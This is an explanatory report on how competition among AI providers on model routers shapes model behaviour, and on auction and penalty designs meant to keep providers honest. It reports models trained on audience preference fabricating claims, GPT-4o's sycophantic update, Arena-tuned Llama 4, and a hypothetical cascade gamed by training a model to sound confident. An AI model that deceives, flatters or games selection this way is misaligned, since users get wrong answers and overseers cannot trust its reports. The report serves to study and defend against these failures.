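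Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, accuracy didn't matter, but each output token cost 1. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a copy of one of the five most profitable agents, after a model had rewritten the copy's prompt at random.

| Market | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
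|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the first market, agents that are right less than 80% of the time go bankrupt because they lose more in fines than they earn. In the second, an agent that uses 309 tokens loses 209 units a round and is bankrupt by the fifth round. The survivors' prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". Accuracy in this model depends on written working, so charging for tokens removed both the working and the accuracy, even though nobody had penalised accuracy.

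In the third condition, the program replaced two agents at random each round, regardless of their results. Accuracy still rose by 29 points, about half the rise in the market that penalised mistakes. Rewriting may itself tend to produce longer and more careful prompts, although with only ten runs the rise could be chance. Without this condition, a reader would have credited the whole improvement to the market.

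The experiment changed prompts rather than a model's weights, and it used one model and one kind of task. The token market was also harsher than a real market, where customers would stop using an agent that was wrong 90% of the time. It most closely resembles a router that compares effective prices on work whose answers nobody checks.

### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models' weights to test whether a model that learns to win customers, voters or readers also learns to deceive them.

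El and Zou used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, or social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful. For each of 1,024 items, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

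They tested the trained models on 1,024 new items. GPT-4o checked each message for false claims and other faults. The table gives the results of the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain | Fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
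| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80.

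The paper's abstract reports relative increases, which sound larger than absolute ones, and it pairs some results from different training methods or models. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from one training method, but the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing paired with it comes from the other. The 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama, and the 22.3% rise in election disinformation comes from Qwen.

Most of the individual changes are also too small to be sure of. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.7 points between two samples of that size. Only the rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is far larger than chance would typically produce, at about four times its standard error. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by about twice its standard error.

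The overall pattern is stronger evidence than any single figure. El and Zou measured five faults in two models, and the fault increased in nine of the ten cases. If increases and decreases were equally likely, that would happen by chance about 1% of the time. The real probability is higher because some of the faults were measured in the same trained models, so the results aren't independent.

The simulated audience is the main weakness, because what a model learns depends on who judges it. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, education and income instead of by a short biography. The trained models again won more often. Populist language in elections rose by 19% on average and misrepresentation in sales by 18%. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 6%.

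Real people also compared the product descriptions Llama wrote before and after training. They preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), so the gain in persuasiveness was not limited to simulated buyers. This comparison didn't test whether real buyers would punish the false claims. A simulated buyer can't look up a product or return it, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrication.

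### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated *Moloch's Bargain* exactly, but *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect in a related setting. Two small Qwen models were trained to act as the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Another model played the juror, and the prosecutor was rewarded for how far the juror moved towards conviction over three rounds. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so any factual claim not based on it could be counted as a fabrication.

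When the juror began with only a 10% belief in guilt, the models made up about one claim per case before training and more than six after 100 training steps. After training, they also made up more claims when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on. The same model played the juror and counted the fabrications, so its errors could affect both the reward and the result.

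Instructions that listed the forbidden tactics helped at first, but the models soon returned to those tactics as training continued. Models taught to recognise fabricated claims did so almost perfectly but became no more honest. Subtracting points for each forbidden tactic worked better, reducing these tactics by more than half, but it also made the models less persuasive than those trained without penalties. If only one developer adopted such penalties, it would therefore lose to rivals under a rule that rewards only persuasion.

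Other results are mixed. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no statistically clear change in deception after 50 steps of similar training. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, the agents in *Evolving Deception* (2026), which bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions, learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more work. But in that study's single-round auctions, agents explicitly allowed to deceive lied more but did not win more often.

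All these experiments rewarded success directly. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) notes that no one had yet tested whether competition raises deception without training that directly rewards success.

### User approval and votes as training targets

The clearest case from a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

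OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Giving approval more weight in the reward can make training favour a less correct answer. Suppose a blunt answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the reward and correctness for the rest, the blunt answer wins by 0.82 to 0.74. If approval counts for 40%, the flattering one wins by 0.78 to 0.74.

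OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because the users had liked the update. The user trial wasn't an independent check, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

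This behaviour was observed, but its cause is uncertain because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and withdrawing it reversed all the changes at once. No router was involved, but a router that chose models by thumbs-up ratings would give every developer the same incentive.

Llama 4 Maverick is a similar case, but with selection by users' votes. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) notes that Chatbot Arena voters tend to prefer bulleted lists and answers of a particular length. The version that Meta had tuned for conversation scored 1417 and, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, reached second place. In the more than 2,000 contests that the site then published, this version consistently gave longer answers with more formatting, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard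 tests* (2025). When the site tested the public version, several older models outperformed it, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews.

Luck among Meta's private variants could explain part of the difference in score, but not the change in style. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds in Meta's defence that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions. The case shows that a developer can tune a model to suit voters. The published comparison covers only votes, so it doesn't show whether the tuned version was less accurate or less honest.

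### Tuning a model to attract a router's requests

Tuning a model to win votes can also make a router more likely to choose it. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) describes a router that maximises its expected win rate in such votes within a limit on average cost. The same choice of models would put the router as high as possible on the leaderboard if it were entered as a single model. A developer whose model pleases voters would therefore gain requests from this router once the router's estimates included the new votes.

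*RIG Open Problems*, from the Ethereum Foundation's Robust Incentives Group, outlines a project to study this directly. The project would adjust a model's parameters so that routers send it more and better requests, much as website owners optimise pages for search engines. It would examine whether this is feasible for small models, what the training would cost, and how it would affect users and the system's costs. It would treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. The group doesn't appear to have published any results. The nearest published work, *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (2025), lets a provider adjust its price but not its model.

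Such tuning would win nothing from a learned router like RouteLLM until someone retrained it, but it could pay at once in a cascade.

Suppose a cheap model answers 100 questions and expresses doubt about 20 of its answers, 12 of which are wrong. The cascade passes those 20 questions to the stronger model, and the cheap model's developer is paid for the other 80. If the developer trains the model to sound confident every time, it is paid for all 100 and its revenue rises by 25%. Users then get 12 wrong answers that the stronger model might have corrected. This is a forecast, but a designer can test whether a cascade is vulnerable by giving it the same answers in confident and doubtful wording.

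### When competition serves users

Competition can also make up for flaws in individual models. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a user can do nearly as well with several biased models as with one perfect model, if their biases can cancel out.

The paper gives the example of a doctor who consults models made by competing drug companies. Suppose half the patients need drug A and half need drug B. The right drug brings a benefit of 1 and the wrong one 0.5. Each company values the patient's benefit, plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its own drug and minus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its rival's. Company A would like a model that always recommends A, which gives patients an average benefit of 0.75 and company B an average of 0.45. If B offers an honest model instead, the doctor switches to it, and patients and B both get an average of 1. Once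 one company offers an honest model, neither can gain by offering a biased one, because the doctor wouldn't choose it.

The formal condition is that some weighted combination of the companies' interests comes within ε of the user's. If the user compares the models and picks the best one, they do at most 2ε worse in any stable outcome than with a perfectly aligned model. In the example, the two biases cancel exactly, so ε is zero.

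Collina and colleagues tested whether the condition is realistic. They wrote 100 variations of an instruction to judge ethical scenarios and 100 of an instruction to rate films. For ethics, the best weighted combination of the resulting judgements had an error 52% lower than the best single variation. For films, the error was more than 70% lower. In small simulated markets, users often gained most when a second model joined the first.

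A bias that all the companies share doesn't cancel out. If both drug companies gained from longer treatment, regardless of who made the drug, no weighting would remove that interest. Developers that charge by the token likewise share an interest in long answers. But the drug companies in the model care what the user does even when the user picks a rival, while a developer on a router earns only when chosen, which gives it a further reason to offer what the chooser wants.

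The effect of competition depends mostly on how much the chooser can see. The theorem assumes that the doctor knows how useful each model will be before choosing one, whereas El and Zou's simulated buyers saw only two sales messages and couldn't check either. Both results can be right, because competition improves the qualities that the chooser can judge but may erode the others. Companies choosing models on OpenRouter may be able to judge a lot, because they have their own private tests, as the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues in a post that Willison quotes.

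The theory also assumes all users have the same aims. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends it to users with different aims. If developers can't adapt their models to each user, the guarantee requires stronger assumptions.

Some benefits of competition are already visible. Token prices have fallen steeply, and malformed tool calls became rarer once OpenRouter began to route around them. Routing each request separately can also reward specialists. A model that is excellent at legal contracts and mediocre at everything else loses any customer who wants one model for all tasks, but if contracts make up 5% of requests, a good router can send it that 5%.

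### How to monitor successive versions

A router's operator can look for harm by comparing each new version of a model with the last, on traits the router rewards and on traits it doesn't. The operator should send the same private prompts, with the same settings, to the developer's own endpoint at every release, so that differences between providers don't affect the result. It should also save the answers, so that it can rescore them when the judge changes, even after the developer has retired the version that produced them.

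| Trait | Test | Warning sign | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Ask for a confidence level with each answer to questions that have known answers | Confidence rises but accuracy doesn't | New wording for the same level of doubt |
| Refusals | Mix harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar | The model refuses fewer harmful requests | A deliberate change of policy |
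| Length | Count tokens per correct answer | Answers grow longer without becoming more accurate | More careful explanations |
| Flattery | Ask the same question with and without a user's mistaken opinion | More answers change to match the opinion | A new memory feature |
| Fabrication | Ask for a sales pitch based on a fixed product description | More claims that the description doesn't support | A general decline in accuracy |

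Detecting a change in how often a rare fault occurs takes a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, the operator needs about 3,800 answers from each version. Detecting the rise from 2.3% to 2.6% that El and Zou reported would take about 36,000. Detecting changes in common traits, such as length, takes far fewer answers.

Before each comparison, the operator should write down which way the routing rule would push each trait. Checking more traits produces more false alarms, as checking more endpoints does, so a change in the predicted direction is better evidence than one found by searching through the results.

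Even a real change in the predicted direction may have causes other than selection. Developers change their data, training methods and policies at the same time, and models can drift without selection, as may have happened with the accuracy of Pilgrim and colleagues' agents. The operator therefore needs a comparison group, such as models whose developers get little of their revenue through routers. Suppose flattery rises from 10% to 16% of answers among models that depend on the router and from 10% to 14% in the comparison group. The operator can then attribute at most 2 of the 6 points to the router, and only if the two groups would otherwise have changed alike. Developers may also copy each other's style, which would spread the effect to the comparison group and hide part of it.

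A change in the routing rule provides another test. Suppose the router stops rewarding speed. If the next few versions of the models that depend on it give more thorough answers, but other models don't, it becomes more likely that the old rule was making answers less thorough.

A developer can get the most direct evidence by training two copies of a model and counting votes, ratings or routing results towards the reward for only one of them. This is expensive for a large model, but a small one may be enough to show the direction of the effect. A router can ask developers to disclose which of these signals they train on. OpenAI disclosed this after withdrawing its update.

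The operator should keep the tests of unrewarded traits private and leave them out of the ranking. If flattery scores affected how much traffic a model received, for example, developers would train on flattery tests, and the operator would need new tests to find out whether the models had really stopped flattering users.

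## Set payments and penalties so that honesty pays

Better tests catch more cheating, but a router can also reduce what providers gain from cheating. Routing is incentive-compatible if a provider can't gain by misstating its costs or overstating its quality before the router chooses, or by delivering less than it promised afterwards.

### Truthful costs

In a reverse auction, sellers bid for a job and the lowest bid wins. Suppose provider X can answer a request for 1 cent and its only rival, Y, needs 1.5 cents. If the router pays the winner its own bid, X has a reason to bid just under 1.5 cents. X will sometimes overestimate Y's bid and lose the request to Y, even though Y costs more to run.

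A second-price auction pays the winner the second-lowest bid instead. X's bid determines whether it wins but not how much it earns. If X bids its true cost of 1 cent, it receives the second-lowest bid of 1.5 cents and makes half a cent. Bidding lower would earn it the same, and bidding 1.6 cents would lose it the job. If Y's cost were 0.8 cents, X could win only by bidding below that, and would then receive 0.8 cents for work that costs it 1 cent.

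This is enough when every answer is equally good. When some providers fail more often than others, the router also needs each provider's failure rate.

### Payment by outcome

Suppose an accepted answer is worth $0.10 to the user and a rejected one is worth nothing. A provider's expected surplus is its chance of acceptance times $0.10, minus the cost of the attempt.

| Provider | Chance of acceptance | Cost | Expected surplus |
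|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | $0.03 | $0.06 |
| B | 80% | $0.01 | $0.07 |
| C | 60% | $0.005 | $0.055 |

B should win. A succeeds more often, but its extra ten points are worth 1 cent and cost 2.

The obvious extension of the second-price auction is to pay the winner the value it claims to provide, minus the runner-up's surplus. C can then win by claiming a 100% success rate, which raises its claimed surplus to $0.095, above B's $0.07. It receives $0.10 − $0.07 = $0.03 whether or not the user accepts the answer, spends $0.005 and earns $0.025.

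To remove this incentive, the router can pay the winner $0.10 only if the answer passes, and charge it the runner-up's surplus in either case. If everyone is truthful, B wins and earns on average

0.8 × $0.10 − $0.06 − $0.01 = $0.01.

If C lies, it still wins, but B is now the runner-up and C earns

0.6 × $0.10 − $0.07 − $0.005 = −$0.015.

The same rule discourages B from lowering quality too far after it has won. Suppose B could switch to a quantized copy that costs $0.004 per answer. If the copy succeeds 70% of the time, B's profit falls from $0.01 to $0.006, so B has no reason to switch. If it succeeds 78% of the time, B's profit rises to $0.014, because the switch saves more than the extra failures cost. The switch doesn't affect the user, who ends up with $0.06 whether or not the answer is accepted. An accepted answer is worth $0.10 to the user, minus a net payment of $0.04, and B pays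 the user $0.06 for a rejected one.

This payment rule comes from fault-tolerant mechanism design, the theory of assigning jobs to self-interested workers who may fail. *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, posted online in 2013) is an early version of a journal article published in 2008. It proves that for a single job, truthful reporting is each worker's best strategy whatever the others report, truthful workers don't lose money on average, and the job goes to the worker with the highest expected surplus. It also argues that the result holds when workers can fail on purpose, because a worker's profit rises and falls with the total surplus.

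The drawback is that B has to pay $0.06 for each failure, and the router can't drop this fine. Porter and colleagues point out that when attempts cost nothing, any rule that never charges the worker makes it profitable to claim that success is certain. The router therefore needs a deposit from B, because it may otherwise be unable to collect the fine.

Settling accounts in batches makes the deposit easier to bear. Over 100 requests, B owes money only if fewer than 60 answers pass, which would almost never happen to a provider with an 80% success rate. The deposit mainly protects against a provider that runs up losses and disappears. If the router settles every 10,000 requests, B can owe at most $600.

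This scheme depends on an accurate and impartial test of whether an answer is acceptable. If the test wrongly passes more than 75% of bad answers, C has the highest apparent surplus and wins without lying. A test that checks only the format of an answer could easily be that lenient. Whoever collects the fines also has a reason to reject good answers, because each false rejection means receiving $0.06 instead of paying $0.04. So neither the user nor a router that keeps the fines should judge the answers. A fixed program that both sides have agreed on in advance, such as a set of automated tests for code, is safer.

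### EA-RAM and imperfect tests

*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) adapts outcome payments to two kinds of error. The router's test can misjudge an answer, and a provider can only estimate its chance of passing. In the paper's mechanism, EA-RAM, every provider sees the request and reports its cost and the probability that its answer will be accepted. The router picks the provider with the highest expected surplus, checks its answer with a test that the router published beforehand, and pays it by the same formula as in the example.

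A provider does best by reporting the surplus it expects based on its chance of passing the test, rather than its chance of being correct. If the test fails 5% of correct answers for being too long, for instance, an honest bid allows for that. Chen and colleagues prove that such a bid is optimal whatever other providers do, provided that knowing rivals' bids would not change the provider's estimate of its own chance of passing.

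That assumption is doubtful, because if every rival expects to do badly on a maths question, the question is probably hard. The paper also proves a weaker result: the gain from lying is at most the value of the answer times the amount by which rivals' bids could shift the provider's estimate. If the answer is worth $0.10 and the estimate could shift by five percentage points, the gain is at most half a cent. That is small compared with the answer's value, but it is half the profit B makes by being honest.

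Errors can also send a request to the wrong provider. The model gives each provider a hidden score for the request, which a function σ converts into a probability of success. The expected loss of surplus is at most

2 × V × L × (test error + provider error),

where V is the value of the answer, L is the steepest slope of σ, and the errors are typical errors in the hidden score. For the commonly used logistic function, L is 1/4. An error of 0.5 would turn an 80% chance of success into about 71% or 87%. If both errors are that large, the bound allows a loss of $0.05 on a $0.10 answer, which is most of B's surplus of $0.07. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the guarantee is weak unless both errors are small.

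In tests on RouterBench, a collection of recorded answers from 11 models, EA-RAM scored higher than five other routers on all six sets of questions. The score was the average quality along each router's best trade-offs between cost and accuracy. EA-RAM led by 0.805 to 0.775 on programming and 0.673 to 0.656 on school maths, but by no more than 0.005 on the other four sets.

The experiment tested whether separate predictions for each model lead to good choices of model. It shows little about whether the payments keep providers honest, because the team trained the predictors that stood in for the providers, and none of them misreported. The models were also old, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the strongest.

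EA-RAM also weakens privacy, because every provider has to see a request before it can bid, including those that won't end up answering it. A customer that doesn't trust a provider with its data would have to bar that provider from bidding as well as from answering.

### STAR and workflows with several steps

Outcome payments are harder to set when one provider's work depends on another's. Suppose a report worth $1 needs a search by one provider and then a draft by another, and no one else can do either step. The report is worthless if either step is missing, so each provider can argue that it contributes almost the full $1. Paying both by contribution would cost nearly twice what the report is worth.

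Porter and colleagues prove that when the value of one task depends on another, or when one task can't start until another succeeds, no mechanism can guarantee truthful reports and the best assignment while protecting both workers and buyer from losses. For tasks that must follow one another, they offer a mechanism in which each worker does best by being honest as long as everyone else is honest, but the buyer may lose money.

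*Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, called STAR. It assumes that the router already knows which providers can do each step and how much work it involves. A provider can lie only about its cost per unit of work.

Even then, the router can't hold a separate auction for each step, because switching providers means processing the earlier text again. Suppose a coding assistant has 100,000 tokens of context. Moving a small edit from an expensive model to a cheap one might save 4 cents on writing. But the cheap model would have to read the context from scratch for 10 cents, while the expensive one could read it from its cache for 5. If the expensive model then has to reread everything to check the edit, for 50 cents instead of 5, the switch adds 46 cents overall. STAR therefore compares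 assignments for the whole workflow.

Its payments extend the second-price idea to varying amounts of work. Suppose a provider would get 3 million tokens of work if it reported a cost below $1 per million, 1 million tokens at a reported cost between $1 and $2, and nothing above that. For each million tokens, the router pays the highest cost the provider could have reported and still kept that work. A provider that reports a cost below $1 therefore gets $1 per million for 2 million tokens and $2 for the other million, or $4 in total. If its true cost is $0.50 per million and it reports that honestly, its profit is $2.50. If it reports $1.20 instead, it gets only 1 million tokens of work, for which it is paid $2, and its profit is $1.50.

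STAR also tries to reduce what the user pays. It ranks providers by a virtual cost,

φ(c) = c + F(c)/f(c),

where c is the reported cost, F(c) is the probability that the provider's cost is at most c, and f(c) is the probability density at c. If costs are spread evenly between a and some upper limit, this simplifies to 2c − a. The adjustment works as a handicap for providers that are usually cheap and could otherwise charge much more than their costs.

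Suppose two providers compete for one task, X with costs spread between $1 and $3 and Y with costs spread between $1.80 and $3. If X's cost is $1.20 and Y's is $2, X wins with or without the handicap. An ordinary second-price auction would pay X $2. With the handicap, X would lose if it reported more than $1.60, so the router pays only $1.60. But the handicap also makes X lose in some cases where it is cheaper. If X's cost were $1.80 and Y's still $2, X's virtual cost would be $2.60 against Y's $2.20, and Y would get the work.

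Liu and colleagues prove that each provider does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others report. If providers' costs are independent and their virtual costs never fall as their costs rise, STAR also has the lowest expected payment of any deterministic mechanism that is truthful and covers every provider's costs. If the router assumes the wrong cost distributions, providers still have no reason to lie, but the user may pay more than necessary.

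In tests on artificial workflows, the handicap cut payments by 22% to 31% when providers' cost distributions differed strongly and by about 10% when they differed mildly. When costs were evenly spread within each provider's range, it saved only 1% to 3%, and most of those savings were too small to distinguish from chance. In one case with strong differences, payments fell from 2.53 to 1.84 while the cost of running the workflow rose from 1.26 to 1.45, so most of the user's saving came out of providers' profits.

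STAR's main weakness is that it assumes the router knows each provider's capabilities and workload. Providers can misreport both by serving a quantized model or overstating the tokens used. A provider that secretly quantizes its model lowers its true unit cost, reports that lower cost honestly and wins more work. A router could use STAR to set prices, but it would need outcome payments or audits to protect quality.

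### Providers that react to a learning router

Many routers send more traffic to providers that have done well instead of holding an auction. Mathematicians study this as the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find out which slot machine pays best. The usual solutions assume that the options have no stake in being chosen, but providers want the traffic.

*Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) models slot machines that each decide how much of their winnings to pass on to the player. Suppose the machines are two providers, one that can produce a value of 1 per request and another that can produce 0.8. If they compete, the better provider passes on slightly more than 0.8, wins nearly all the requests and keeps about 0.2 on each. If both pass on nothing, the router can't tell them apart and divides the traffic evenly. Averaged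 over all requests, the providers then keep 0.5 and 0.4, so both earn more than they would by competing, and the user gets nothing.

The providers can maintain this arrangement without talking to each other, as long as they can see which of them gets each request. Each can then start competing again if the other takes more than its share. The theorem covers every learning rule that guarantees results almost as good as the best single provider's, however the providers' results vary. For each such rule, there are markets in which the arrangement is stable, meaning that no provider gains much by leaving it. The theorem doesn't prove that providers will find the arrangement, which also requires their abilities to be fairly close.

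A router can make such collusion harder by not publishing who served each request. *Robust and Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (2023) analyses the case where participants know only their own history.

Braverman and colleagues also propose a rule that works better. Each provider reports how much value it can deliver, and the router rewards accurate reports. The router then gives the best provider the remaining requests, as long as that provider delivers at least the value that the second-best could have delivered. If it falls short once, the router never uses it again. This rule suits sellers that can decide exactly how much value to pass on, such as by setting a discount. But the quality of an AI model's answers varies by chance, so the router would soon exclude every provider.

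### "Pay for the Second-Best Service"

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pay for The Second-Best Service*, adapt the idea to AI providers that may secretly use a cheaper model or bill for extra tokens. Prices per token are fixed and public. The router proceeds in three steps:

1. It sends each provider the same number of test requests and calculates the average benefit to the user, which is the value of the answers minus the bill.
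2. It gives most of the other requests to the best provider, which has to match the runner-up's average benefit within a margin for chance. If the average falls too low, the provider loses the rest of these requests.
3. It sends the providers further requests without checking the results, as a reward for honest work earlier.

In the third step, requests go unchecked, and a provider's best strategy is to serve its cheapest model and bill for the longest possible answer. But each provider gets more of these requests if it did well in the tests and billed for few tokens, and the prospect of getting them keeps it honest at the start. In a simulation with a million requests and three providers, each provider handled about 4,000 test requests, and the three together handled at least 24,000 unchecked ones. A router could presumably pay an equivalent bonus in cash instead, which would spare its users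 the bad answers.

Cao and colleagues prove that honest testing, followed by second-best service, is close to each provider's best strategy, and that the user's total benefit comes close to what the second-best provider would give if it were honest. They also prove that no mechanism of this kind can guarantee more. Suppose the best provider could give the user 8 cents of benefit per request and the runner-up 6. The router can't guarantee the user any fixed share of the 2-cent difference, because to make every possible best provider reveal how good it is, the router would have to promise it more requests than there are.

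The proof of the mechanism assumes that a provider's more expensive models always serve the user better, that providers know exactly how their models perform, and that nobody colludes. It also assumes that the user follows the rules, though Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a user might gain by misstating the number of test requests.

In the simulation, each provider could use any of three models, including versions of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, to solve problems about the maximum flow through a network. The team tried all 216 combinations of six strategies. On average, the strong provider earned most by following the recommended strategy. The team tested only six strategies, so a cleverer one might earn more, though the theorem gives some protection against this where its assumptions hold.

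The guarantee protects the value a user receives, but it doesn't make providers honest. A provider that could offer 8 cents of benefit only has to offer 6, and its best strategy is to use a cheaper model or inflate the bill until the user's benefit falls to 6 cents. In the simulation, a provider that changed models but reported tokens truthfully earned less than one that changed models and misreported tokens. Outcome payments also leave the user with the runner-up's surplus, but they let the best provider keep its advantage openly as profit. A guarantee of second-best value would not protect a researcher who needs answers from the exact model advertised.

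### Auctions that learn quality

A router can also combine an auction with its own record of quality. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) proposes an auction in which providers bid before each request and the router grades each answer. The router excludes a provider once its average grade is too low to be explained by chance. The lowest bidder among the rest usually wins and receives roughly the second-lowest bid, with an allowance for providers the router has seldom tried.

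A provider that prepares for the worst case, and knows neither its rivals' costs nor how many requests remain, provably does best by bidding its estimated cost. In simulations with 70,000 requests, the router eventually sent at least 96% of them to the cheapest provider that met the standard.

Users didn't always save money. On graduate-level science questions, where the two qualified providers had similar costs, users paid 10% less than the lowest listed price from a qualified provider. On school maths, they paid 51% more because the nearest qualified rival was much more expensive. These figures rest on assumed costs derived from listed prices, but they still show that a second-price auction can be a bad deal for the user when one provider has a large cost advantage.

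This auction pays for meeting a minimum standard, so a provider gains nothing by exceeding it. The analysis also assumes that quality stays the same. Suppose a provider has 10,000 graded answers averaging 90% accuracy, and the minimum is 80%. If its accuracy drops to 60%, its lifetime average stays above the minimum for another 5,000 requests, and the margin allowed for chance variation delays exclusion further. A moving average over recent requests would catch the drop sooner.

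If bids affect which providers the router tests, a provider might also bid low to get tested, or to keep a rival from being tested, and so influence later prices. *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (Chen, Feng and Zhao, 2026) avoids this by testing every provider first, regardless of bids, and never updating the results. Truthful bidding is then exactly optimal. With ten providers, 30 types of task and a million requests, the paper's formula gives about 67,000 test requests. A faster method needs roughly 17,000. It keeps learning which provider to choose but freezes the estimates it uses for payment, and truthful bidding is only approximately optimal.

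Chen, Feng and Zhao also found gaps in the proof that an earlier auction for choosing AI providers is exactly truthful, so the claim remains unproven. Their own exact method relies on frozen test results, which soon go out of date when providers change their software.

### How large a penalty has to be

A router that can't grade every answer can instead audit providers and penalise those that it catches. Suppose a provider saves $200 a day by cheating, and the router has a 1% chance of catching it on any given day. The expected daily penalty is 1% of whatever exclusion costs the provider. Cheating is unprofitable only if

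0.01 × cost of exclusion > $200,

so exclusion has to cost more than $20,000. In general, the penalty must exceed the daily saving divided by the daily chance of detection. If better audits raise that chance to 10%, a loss of just over $2,000 is enough.

The cost of exclusion depends on the provider's honest profit. To deter a provider that honestly makes $500 a day through the router, a ban has to last more than 40 days, or more than 200 if the profit is $100 a day. A rule that stops traffic only until the provider recovers is much weaker. If recovery takes three days, the provider with the $500 daily profit loses $1,500, and the router would need a daily detection rate above 13% to deter it. A provider that plans to leave the market has no future profit to lose, so only a deposit or a delayed payment can deter it.

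False alarms raise the necessary penalty because they can exclude an honest provider. If the daily chance of exclusion is 1% for a cheat and 0.5% for an honest provider, honesty lowers the risk by only half a percentage point. The penalty then has to exceed $40,000, and false alarms would cost an honest provider an average of $200 a day, as much as a cheat saves. The router should therefore confirm a failed audit with a new test before imposing a large penalty.

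### Collusion, new names and newcomers

Second-price auctions give providers a reason to collude because each provider's payment depends on its rivals' bids. In the earlier example, A could agree not to bid. C would then be the runner-up with a surplus of $0.055, and B's profit would rise from $0.01 to $0.015. Over a million requests, A and B would have an extra $5,000 to share. If C also did not bid, B would earn $0.07 per request and the user would get no surplus.

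A router can limit the damage by setting a minimum surplus before the auction. With a minimum of $0.05, B would have to pay at least that much for each request even if nobody else bid. Providers would still do best by bidding truthfully, since none of them could influence the minimum. The router would have to turn down any provider whose surplus was below the minimum, so setting it high could leave some requests unanswered.

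An auction with a single winner discourages providers from listing duplicate endpoints, which could bring them more traffic under a rule that splits traffic among providers. If B listed a second copy of itself with the same bid, the copy would become the runner-up and raise the charge to $0.07, reducing B's profit to zero.

But duplicates can still profit if the router pays for trials. In the science experiment by Rontogiannis and colleagues, a qualified provider that kept losing the auction was still owed about 3,000 of the 70,000 requests, at the maximum payment. A provider listed under several names would be owed trials for each one. *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* (2021) develops a learning rule meant to withstand such copies. A simpler solution, if the router can verify who owns each endpoint, is to give each owner a single allowance of trials.

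A banned provider can also return under a new name. If starting again costs it $2,000, including the traffic it loses while building a new record, a ban can't cost it more than that. If cheating saves it $200 a day, the ban deters cheating only when the daily chance of detection is above 10%. When detection is less likely, a deposit can make the penalty large enough, because a provider caught cheating forfeits it and has to pay another to return.

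A $20,000 deposit might keep out an honest startup, but the router can require a smaller deposit if it also limits the newcomer's traffic. A provider with a twentieth of the traffic would save about $10 a day by cheating, so at a 1% detection rate a deposit of just over $1,000 is enough. The deposit can then grow with the provider's share of requests.

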